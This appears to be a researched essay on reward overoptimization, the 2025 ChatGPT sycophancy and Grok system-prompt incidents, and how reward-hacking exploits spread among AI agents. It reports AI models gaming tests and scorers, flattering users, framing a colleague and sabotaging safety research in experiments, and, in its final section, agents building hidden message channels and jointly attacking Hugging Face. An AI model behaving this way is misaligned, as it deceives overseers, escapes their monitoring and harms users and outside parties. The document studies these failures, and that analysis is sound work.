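Developers can also skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the recorded comparisons, as in direct preference optimization (DPO). Training raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the other one, with both measured against the starting model. Overoptimization can still occur, even though there is no separate evaluator to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods on summaries of Reddit posts. Quality, measured by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset, again rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting points. When the researchers allowed large movements, the models often did best after seeing only a quarter of the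 data. The reinforcement-learning formula from 2022 fit these results well, though a quadratic in $d$ fit about equally well.

The language model has in effect become its own reward model. Its implicit score for an answer is how much more likely it has become to give that answer, and the comparisons don't determine this score for answers that nobody compared. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with one question and three possible answers. The labels rank the first answer above the second once and the second above the first once, and they don't cover the third. A model that gives the first two answers equally often fits these labels as well as possible, and so does a model that always gives the third.

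In these experiments, smaller models overoptimized more. The model with 1 billion parameters got worse almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model deteriorated less. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier finding about the size of the agent, because in DPO the agent and the evaluator are the same network, so enlarging one also enlarges the other.

AI judges with written standards have similar problems. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer medical and scientific questions. An AI judge scored each answer against a rubric, a list of specific criteria. When the judge was GPT-4o-mini, a fairly weak model, its scores rose sharply, but scores from a panel of three stronger models rose much less and then leveled off. On medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the judge's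 newly awarded credit at the first check and 65% by the end. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, performance peaked at training step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The share of false credit grew by about the same amount whether the trained model had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters.

The judge's most common mistake was to give credit when an answer met only one of two requirements. For example, if a rubric asked whether the exits were marked and unlocked, the judge might accept a report that they were marked. A stronger judge made far fewer of these mistakes, and HealthBench performance kept improving until the end of training. But even a strong judge couldn't make up for what the rubrics left out. Judges that used the rubrics preferred the trained model's answers, while judges that compared overall quality preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers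 had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant.

The ruler might try several judges on old reports and choose the one that agrees with him most often. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that this method can pick the wrong judge. They trained AI judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict which of two stories a gold judge with 32 billion would prefer. Judges that reasoned in writing before their verdict were more accurate on a fixed test set than verdict-only judges. But language models trained with the verdict-only judges reached the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons.

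One language model trained with a reasoning judge reached a rating of 803 on a chess-style scale and then fell to 501. By the same stage, a language model whose judge had received no special training had reached 542. The researchers had also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so reasoning may not have caused the decline, and a smaller check with a different gold judge was inconclusive. Still, training produces stories that aren't in the test set, and a judge's accuracy on that set doesn't show how accurately it will rate the new stories. Models trained with larger judges were generally better, even when the judge was already larger than the model.

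### When the gold standard is itself a model

Because the gold model defines true quality, Gao and colleagues could measure only the failures that the gold model would score as failures. They studied signals that can be gamed, not mistaken judgments. If the gold model had scored locked exits as harmless, a proxy that learned to do the same would have counted as more accurate. They acknowledge that labels can also fail to match what people want, and mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The gold model is also not always a good substitute for a person. In the riddle about holes and water, it gave the pothole a higher score than the sponge.

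The gold model and its proxies were also all versions of GPT-3. Gao and colleagues list the correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not carry over to real settings. If both models overrate the same kind of answer, their scores rise together and no gap appears, so the experiment may have understated the problem. The choice of gold model matters less for the shape of the curves, at least if its bias is constant. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a judge that is always too harsh or too lenient can't make the gold score fall while the proxy score rises, though a bias that grows as answers become stranger could.

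The newer experiments deal with some of these weaknesses. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel from three companies, and it agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another. But no one in these studies trained a model close to the current frontier, and the gold standard was nearly always another model.

### Few judgments and a lot of computing power

The ruler now has 10,000 inspectors that can write and compare reports all day, but he can still judge only a few himself. How much optimization can his judgments support? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, answer this for a simplified model in which the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve. Let $M$ be the number of comparisons and $K$ the largest KL divergence that the optimizer may use. They prove that the average gain in true quality is at most

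$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality, and $p$ is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. They also prove that a suitable choice of comparisons and proxy achieves a gain of the same order. Up to constant factors, the achievable gain therefore grows as the square root of the smaller of $\log M$ and $K$.

Both limits arise because the best of $m$ draws from a bell curve is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above average when $m$ is large. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which on average about $2pM$ are relevant to the question at hand. In the simplified model, the comparisons give no information about any other answer, so they can at most identify the best of those $2pM$. A divergence of $K$ gives the other limit because it allows roughly as much selection as choosing from $e^K$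 answers.

Suppose the ruler's comparisons cover 1,000 relevant reports. His gain can't exceed about $3.7\sigma$, however much computing power he has. If he could recognize the best of a billion reports, he might gain up to $6.3\sigma$, but he can't identify it from his comparisons. They can support optimization only up to a divergence of about 6.9, which corresponds to choosing the best of roughly 2,700 reports. Covering a million relevant reports instead of 1,000 would raise the limit on his gain by only 41%.

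The theorem limits how much the ruler can gain from searching, but it doesn't predict that searching past that limit will make things worse. With an ideal proxy, further search would just bring no more gain. A real proxy will also give high scores to reports unlike any he has judged, and a harder search finds more of them. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting $K$ grow in proportion to $\log(pM)$. Slower growth leaves some of the possible gain unused, and faster growth risks overoptimization. When 10,000 agents search against the same scorer, they can easily exceed the recommended amount of search.

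Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score as the number of answers to choose from rose to 8,192. When the labels contained no noise, the square root of $\log M$ explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in these peaks. It also fit well when about a third of the labels disagreed with the gold model's scores. For the smallest proxies, however, $\log M$ without the square root did about equally well. The formula fits somewhat surprisingly well, since the qualities of real answers didn't follow a perfect bell curve and the proxies could presumably generalize to answers outside their comparisons. They leave tests with human judgments and with training of the language model to future work.

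The ceiling applies to improvement over the starting model, which may already have learned a great deal about fire safety before the ruler judges anything. If it has, he may need only a little optimization, which will preserve what the model has learned. His task is harder if he wants something that the starting model rarely does, because he then needs a lot of optimization and has few judgments to guide it. Human inspectors differ because they can bring evidence from factories that the ruler has never seen, though he has to be willing to listen.

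The ruler can also spread out his judgments. He can judge some reports, train the model for a while, and then judge its new reports. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same total distance into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add $\beta d\log k$ to the final gold score under reinforcement learning. They assume that each new reward model is as good as the first, and they didn't test the prediction. If it is right, going from one round to 10 helps as much as going from 10 to 100. But each round needs new judgments, and the ruler was already short of them.

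## How one mistaken change in evaluation reaches every copy of a model

In the laboratory experiments, researchers used a gold model to see when training had begun to do harm. A company that updates a public chatbot has nothing equivalent, so if its own tests miss a mistake, its users find it. This happened in 2025 with ChatGPT, after OpenAI changed what training rewarded, and with Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, after a change to the chatbot's instructions.

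### A reward for pleasing users

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in the spring of 2025, and OpenAI had released five major updates to it in about a year. For each update, engineers tested many small changes to the training separately and then combined them. The reinforcement learning used several reward signals with different weights, including whether an answer was correct, safe and liked by users.

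According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

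This can happen without any signal becoming less accurate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the primary signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings put the flattering one ahead by two points. If the user ratings carry 20% of the weight, the honest answer leads by $0.8-0.4=0.4$ points. Either of two training changes alone would raise that weight to 30%, leaving the honest answer ahead by 0.1. Both together would raise it to 40%, putting the flattering answer ahead by 0.2. Engineers who tested each change separately would have approved both. OpenAI likewise reports that each of its changes had looked beneficial individually.

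The combined model also did well on OpenAI's standard pre-release tests, none of which measured sycophancy. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who spend time talking with each new model, said its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

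Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a fuller account in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Users in the A/B test were more likely to return to the new version each day, and OpenAI had come to treat the rate of return as an important measure of success. The doubts came from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. Three employees said that the team opened a chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI, by contrast, says that its hands-on testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. On both accounts, testers noticed something that the measurements had missed, and OpenAI followed the measurements.

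The A/B test was also less independent of the training than it looked. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of feedback that the training had just started using as a reward. If users press thumbs-up for flattery, their feedback will train the model to flatter and then help it pass the test.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. Users complained at once. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when one user mockingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the update was a failure. Late that night it edited the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives along with each user's message. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours, so the episode lasted roughly five days. At the time, 500 million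 people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The problem was mainly a faulty signal rather than a mistaken standard, since OpenAI's written rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy. But people also played a part, because they decided which evidence to believe and then released the model.

### An instruction for every conversation

A mistaken instruction can take effect without training. Grok replies publicly on X, xAI's social network, when users mention it in a post. Its system prompt applies to all these conversations, so whoever can edit the prompt can change every reply from then on.

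The first widely noticed case of 2025 was a small one in February, when users who asked Grok to explain its reasoning found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin replied that an employee had made the change thinking it would help, that Musk wasn't involved, and that xAI had reversed it as soon as users pointed it out.

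It happened again in May, more conspicuously, when people who asked Grok about baseball or video games received comments on a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that Musk had promoted and that a South African court had called imagined. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photograph from a dog show, asked whether it was true, and got a reply on the same topic. She concluded that someone had hard-coded a response and made it appear far more often than intended, according to Euronews' *Why was Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok preoccupied with 'white genocide'?* (2025).

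xAI's explanation came late on Thursday, May 15, after it had ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the statement. Someone had made an unauthorized change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday, bypassing the company's review of such changes. It directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI didn't name the person or publish the wording.

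Users noticed the strange replies on Wednesday afternoon, and the replies had stopped by Thursday morning, according to CNBC's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it 'appears that I was instructed'* (2025). If the change was made early on Wednesday, as xAI says, the error lasted about a day at most. But Nolan and Smith (2025), in *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'*, wrote on Thursday morning that users had seen the pattern "over the last few days", which is hard to reconcile with xAI's starting time.

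The July case began with a deliberate change. Musk had complained in June that Grok was repeating established news media, and on July 4 he announced that xAI had improved it. That weekend the company told Grok to assume that subjective views from the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. By July 8, Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". It repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour, according to the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) from Senator Hickenlooper's office.

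Accounts of the cause differ. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) traces the behavior to the weekend's instruction about politically incorrect claims, which xAI removed on Tuesday. xAI blamed a different change, made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday, that accidentally restored old instructions. Its engineers tested the instructions with parts removed and identified three harmful lines: one about not fearing to offend the politically correct, one about matching the tone of the post, and one about replying engagingly, as a human would. xAI concluded that these lines made Grok echo any hatred already in a conversation, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

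MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* reports that the prompt xAI published a few days later for its next model, Grok 4, included the "politically incorrect" line. So xAI apparently believed its own explanation, though outsiders couldn't repeat its experiments on the system as it had been running. If the explanation is right, a test on ordinary conversations might have found nothing wrong, because an instruction to match the tone of a post is harmless in, for example, a thread about gardening.

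xAI says the faulty update was live for 16 hours, which would put its end at about 3 p.m. on Tuesday. That agrees with NPR's report that Grok's text replies stopped that afternoon. But xAI also says that its staff noticed the bad replies in the morning, so Grok kept posting for at least three hours after the company knew.

### Who could object, and who could stop it

Some people at OpenAI who knew the company's standard well and had used the model objected before the update went out. They could tell their superiors that something was wrong, but they could not block the release. At that time, OpenAI would block a launch over certain safety test results but didn't formally treat a model's personality as a reason to do so. Willison (2025) thinks the biggest failure of the episode was that OpenAI trusted automated tests and A/B results over its human testers.

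This judgment benefits from hindsight. A harmless change of style could also make a model feel slightly off, and OpenAI's two posts don't report how often testers had doubted updates that turned out well. If such doubts are common, a company that always acted on them would rarely release anything. Even so, the testers' doubts deserved more weight than a simple count would give them, because the testers' judgment had less in common with the training than the A/B test did. OpenAI has since promised to let concerns about behavior block a launch, even when they are hard to quantify and the A/B results look good.

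At xAI, the February change required only one employee who thought it was a good idea. A review process existed by May, but whoever edited the prompt bypassed it, so no reviewer had a chance to object. According to xAI, nobody intended to use the old instructions in July, so staff couldn't object because they didn't know the instructions were in force. The staff who noticed the results had more power than OpenAI's testers because they could switch Grok off, but they did so after the posts were already public.

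After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts so that outsiders could review each change. This helped somewhat in July. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that by Tuesday morning users were already criticizing the weekend's instructions. Users could read a deliberate change and object to it, but xAI could ignore them, and a published prompt gives little warning of old instructions that return by accident.

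A human organization would have had thousands of employees between the people who write the instructions and the people who read the replies. If a press office told its staff to bring up South African farms whenever someone asked about baseball, many would at least ask whether the memo was a mistake. Grok's copies all brought up the farms. There was some resistance, since several replies mentioned that courts had rejected the claim of genocide. When *Fortune* asked about this, Grok even said that xAI had told it to accept the claim and that this conflicted with its design. But chatbots often invent such explanations, and no copy could report the problem to anyone at xAI who would act on it.

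Grok 4, which xAI released on July 9, looked for Musk's opinion before answering some questions. This habit is even less helpful to a ruler who wants honest advice. xAI responded by instructing Grok to base its answers on its "independent analysis" and not on the stated beliefs of Musk or the company, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). An inspector with the same habit would learn that the ruler considers locked exits harmless, and could repeat that error even if the ruler's instructions never mentioned exits.

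### One correction for every copy

The best argument for central control is that one correction can also reach every copy. OpenAI mitigated much of the flattery with a single edit on a Sunday night, and within about two days it had replaced the model for all users. If a correction like this were sent to human officials, some would miss it, some would misread it, and others would keep following the old rule because they preferred it.

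Faster correction can outweigh the harm of everyone making the same error. Suppose 10,000 human inspectors each visit one factory a day, and a bad instruction misleads a tenth of them for 250 working days before it is corrected. They produce 250,000 bad reports. If the same instruction misleads all of 10,000 AI inspectors working at the same rate, but the ruler corrects it after five days, they produce 50,000. The AI inspectors do worse only if the error lasts longer than 25 days.

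So the outcome depends largely on how soon someone notices the mistake, and correcting it quickly doesn't help anyone notice it sooner. In these cases the alarm came mostly from people outside the two companies. OpenAI thanked everyone who had spoken up. xAI removed Grok's antisemitic posts after complaints from users and the Anti-Defamation League, which fights antisemitism, according to Reuters' *Antisemitic Posts on X by Grok Chatbot Raise Questions about Musk's xAI* (2025). xAI credited "millions of users on X" with helping it find faults quickly, in a statement quoted in CBS News' *Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot on X, posts antisemitic comments, later deleted*. Turkey blocked some access to Grok, and Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission.

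Those people could see the replies, recognize them as absurd and complain without asking anyone's permission. The ruler's inspectors, however, send their reports to him. Factory workers may never learn that an inspector has approved a locked exit, and if they do, they may be afraid to complain.

Less absurd errors last longer, even in a public product. The March version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored in April was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the last couple of updates had the problem. But the March version was better at mathematics, science and coding than its predecessors, and OpenAI didn't want to give that up. OpenAI didn't release a less validating default model, GPT-5, until August. The *Times* found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who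 died, though it doesn't attribute these cases to any single update.

An error that training has put into a model's weights can also remain after the reward that caused it is gone. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, the company found that ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" 175% more often than before, but saw no cause for alarm. A few months later, goblins appeared even more often, and OpenAI traced them to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, this reward tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

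The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of goblins. During training, however, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without that personality, where the reward never applied. Some of the model's own answers then became training examples, which could strengthen the habit. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then and had the same habit. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, telling the model not to mention goblins. It also published a command that let users remove the instruction.

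An instruction can therefore hide an error introduced in training without removing it, and sometimes it can't even hide it. On July 12, after Grok's antisemitic posts, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) quotes him as saying there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", meaning the underlying model. He hoped the next model would be better.

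Someone must also decide what counts as a correction. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, it answered misinformation and disinformation. WBUR (2025) reports that Musk disliked this answer and promised to "fix that by morning", and that the new answer was low fertility rates, one of his long-standing concerns. The *New York Times* later put 41 political questions to Grok under system prompts that xAI had used at different times. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, xAI's edits had favored conservative positions, sometimes in direct response to Musk's complaints. A ruler who believes that locked exits are harmless could likewise read one inspector's warning in the evening and have all 10,000 inspectors stop giving such warnings by the next day.

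## How agents facing the same scorer find and spread the same exploit

OpenAI and xAI introduced the errors of 2025 themselves, and their chatbots passed them on to users. Agents can also discover a flaw in the scorer that nobody knew about. An exploit uses such a flaw to get a high score without doing the work. If one scorer grades 10,000 agents, an exploit that works for one will probably work for all. Training can reward the exploit and build it into the weights that every copy shares. Copies can also find it separately because they reason alike, or one agent can share it with the others.

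### Why the number of attempts matters

Suppose a scorer's errors average zero and have a typical size of $\sigma$. The score of a report chosen at random is then right on average. But if agents make $K$ attempts and the ruler keeps the one with the highest score, he will tend to keep a report that the scorer overrated. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the winner's score overstates its quality, on average, by at most

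$$\sigma\sqrt{2\log K}.$$

The reasoning is short. The winner's error can't exceed the largest error among the $K$ attempts. Call that largest error $m$, and the error on attempt $k$ simply $e_k$. For any positive number $\lambda$,

$$e^{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[m]}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda m}\big]\;\le\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda e_k}\big]\;\le\;K e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

The first step holds because the exponential curve bends upward, and the second because one term of a sum of positive numbers can't exceed the whole sum. The third assumes that large errors are no more common than under a bell curve. Taking logarithms gives $\mathbb{E}[m]\le(\log K)/\lambda+\lambda\sigma^2/2$, and choosing $\lambda=\sqrt{2\log K}/\sigma$ minimizes the right-hand side.

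The bound is about $3.7\sigma$ for 1,000 attempts and $5.3\sigma$ for a million. If the scorer is typically off by 10 points, the best-scoring report out of a million could be overrated by as much as 53 points on average. The ruler may also lose quality by choosing that report, because he may have passed over a better one. Afrin and Shihab show that this loss is on average at most twice the first bound. The bound on overrating rises slowly with every further attempt, whereas the quality the ruler could gain from search was capped by how many reports he had judged.

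The bound holds even if the attempts aren't independent. But if all the copies submit the same report, the largest error is no larger than a single agent would produce, so agents that think too much alike search less widely than you would expect from their number. The bound does require the errors to average zero, and any constant bias in the scorer adds directly to the overstatement.

A more demanding assumption is that the expected error on the next attempt is zero, given everything the agents have seen so far. Agents may still use past scores to decide what to try next. But an agent that has found an exploit can produce an overrated report whenever it likes, which breaks the assumption, and from then on the formula offers no protection.

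Running many agents makes that first discovery much more likely. Suppose one attempt in 100,000 finds an exploit. An agent that makes 10 attempts a day would need 27 years on average to find it. With 10,000 such agents, there is a 63% chance that at least one finds it on the first day. The effect of the discovery then depends on whether it reaches other agents.

### When training rewards the exploit

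In a technical report published in August 2026, OpenAI describes an agent in training that had to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent found a gap in the set-up that let it reach the original, which it copied. The copy matched, so the agent earned a reward, and training made the behavior more likely. When OpenAI later reviewed the training runs behind two of its models, it found that this kind of cheating had increased as training went on.

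Agents in a training run all contribute to one set of weights, so an exploit that one agent finds by chance can change every later copy without the agents communicating. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the exploits it has observed. A patch stops an exploit from earning further rewards, but the habit can persist afterward, as it did with ChatGPT's goblins.

Models that learn one exploit can also cheat on tasks where that exploit doesn't work. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. After training on some of these kinds, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models cheated more on kinds they hadn't trained on. Qwen models did so only when researchers explicitly asked them to cheat.

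More seriously, a model that learns to cheat on tests may also behave badly in ways that have nothing to do with tests. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported this result in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They used coding tasks from the company's real training that a model could pass with any of three known tricks. The model learned about the tricks either from its instructions or from earlier training on synthetic documents, such as invented articles. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for passing. After the model learned to cheat, the researchers ran six tests of its behavior in other situations. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged research on AI safety.

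Outsiders couldn't inspect Anthropic's models or tasks, so Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. The models usually learned to cheat, but the wider misconduct was inconsistent. In one test, the model acts as a trading assistant that can expand its own role by framing a colleague for breaking the rules. A 7-billion-parameter model did this in 65% of trials after one training run and 39% after another. Averaged over all the tests, however, the misconduct rate was only 13% and 10% for these two runs, and about 6% for two runs of a 32-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's misconduct also rose slightly when it trained on the same tasks with the exploits removed, so cheating may not explain all of it.

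In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer effect in a 70-billion-parameter model they trained on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. Misconduct rose as the model began to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to cheat. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case prevented most of the increase. MacDiarmid and colleagues had also found that this worked, apparently because the model then has no reason to connect cheating with being bad. Golechha and colleagues, however, saw no measurable benefit.

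Jose and Stastny then tried to teach the model the same view in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find faults in tests. The model adopted the view in conversation and defended it in debates. But after it learned to cheat, its runs had misconduct scores between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had not been trained on the documents. Similarly, the ruler's inspectors could defend his ten sentences on factory safety very well while learning something else from their rewards.

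The strongest contrary evidence comes from Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*. They trained two large open models on a varied set of exploitable coding tasks without telling them about any exploits. Both models cheated often, including on some unfamiliar tasks, but their scores on Anthropic's six tests stayed near zero. The scores stayed low even when a model kept cheating despite an added instruction that cheating was a sign of a broken, misaligned model. Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that the models learned a set of tricks rather than a general disposition. A commenter on their post claimed that others had also failed to produce the wider effect and had never published their attempts.

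It is still unclear which conditions cause wider misconduct. The choice of model seems to matter, and the synthetic documents may too, because they could teach a model to see cheating as part of a bad character. In the ruler's case, a flaw in how he scores fire safety could make every inspector more willing to frame a colleague.

### The same idea in many copies

Copies can also converge on an exploit after training, without contact. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents coding problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. The instructions told them not to get around the tests, and to stop and explain if a task was impossible. Only 7% of the agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of past work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty, so no agent could have copied another.

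Most of the difference came from one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated. The agents were all copies of one model, so a sentence that made cheating more attractive to one copy did the same to the rest. The ruler could cause a similar change by mentioning in his instructions that he pays attention to the number of measurements in a report.

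### Passing it on

Once a record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid then varied the record's notes on the same piece of code. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw these cheats in the record still cheated. Agents seem to treat the acceptance label as permission, but they can also learn a working method from the code, even after a reviewer has rejected it.

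Honest agents could reduce cheating by warning others early. When agents could see one cheat with no label on it, 61 of 80 cheated. One warning in the team chat reduced this to 12, and a second warning reduced it to 2. But when the record already marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbors, and planted one persistent cheat in each network. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, while the others cheated 2% of the time. But none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so cheating doesn't always spread, even among copies of the same model.

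An exploit can also spread from one company's model to another's. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open models until they cheated, then gave the code those models wrote to other models as examples for different tasks. After seeing ten examples from one of the small models, Claude Opus 4.7 used the exploit in 85% of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in about 77%, Claude Opus 5 in 17%, and GPT-5.5 in less than 1%. The other small model's exploit looked more out of place in ordinary code and spread much less.

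A ruler who buys half his inspectors from a second company gains some protection, but how much depends on the model he buys and may change with the next version. When models in Vaid's experiments could see an accepted cheat, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, while every OpenAI model tested became more likely to cheat. A low cheating rate isn't always a sign of honesty because, as Hu and colleagues point out, some models may be unable to carry out the exploit.

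Whether a rare exploit spreads or dies out depends partly on how hard the honest work is. In the set-up that Hu and colleagues analyze, each agent looks at $k$ examples that passed the scorer. Suppose a small fraction $x$ of passing work is cheating, an agent that sees one such example copies it with probability $\theta$, and an agent that sees none passes honestly with probability $u$. About $kx$ of the agents will see a cheat, so the fraction in the next generation is roughly

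$$x_{\text{next}}\approx\frac{k\theta}{u}\,x.$$

With five examples and a 10% chance of copying, cheating shrinks if 80% of honest attempts succeed, because the multiplier is about 0.63. If only 40% succeed, the multiplier is 1.25 and cheating grows. The experiments followed the same pattern. When the researchers used all the tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the cheating, but on hard tasks cheating could persist or grow after the original cheating model was gone. In some of these chains, the comments justifying the exploit also became more persuasive as agents copied it.

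An AI agent that assigns tasks to others can spread cheating without cheating itself. Hu and colleagues found that such an agent may favor agents that cheat, because their work passes. Code review reduced the number of cheats that got through, but separate AI reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, all three ways of sharing an exploit contributed to a real attack. OpenAI was testing models, mainly an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, on ExploitGym, which measures whether an agent can break into software through a specified weakness. Some safeguards were switched off for the tests. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research.

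OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. Some of them noticed traces of the others in a shared software store and began to leave messages there. About 1,200 agents eventually used this improvised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% soon joined the attack.

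Many of the agents had tasks that could not be done. According to OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Copies of the same model, each facing a task with no honest solution, had separately looked for a way around it. Training had also prepared them to do this, as OpenAI found that agents had sometimes earned rewards in training after probing their surroundings or contacting one another through improvised channels. The more serious kinds of unauthorized communication had increased sharply during one of the training runs that led to the research model.

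The board let the agents divide the work. One agent became a coordinator and issued roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had at some point received work derived from its assignments. The agents developed rules for claiming tasks and halting others' work, though they sometimes interfered with one another. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of a passing score, because the results would help the other agents.

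Sharing a scorer gave the agents a reason to cooperate. A general way to fool it would have let every agent with an impossible task pass, so what one agent learned was useful to hundreds of others. If each group had faced a different scorer, a discovery would have been less useful outside the group. People also collude to game a shared measure, as Soviet factory managers did, but they have to find colleagues they can trust.

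METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions. Agents did ask for material about the tests early on, but METR's account fits the later evidence better, because many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution to steal.

The agents had also found a general cheat long before the attack, within four hours according to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators. They could produce the answer each task required, but a published paper on ExploitGym had led them to expect that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never turned on such a check, and the simple cheat would have worked. More than a thousand agents compared notes for days without correcting this mistake, and much of their effort, including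 the attack, was based on it.

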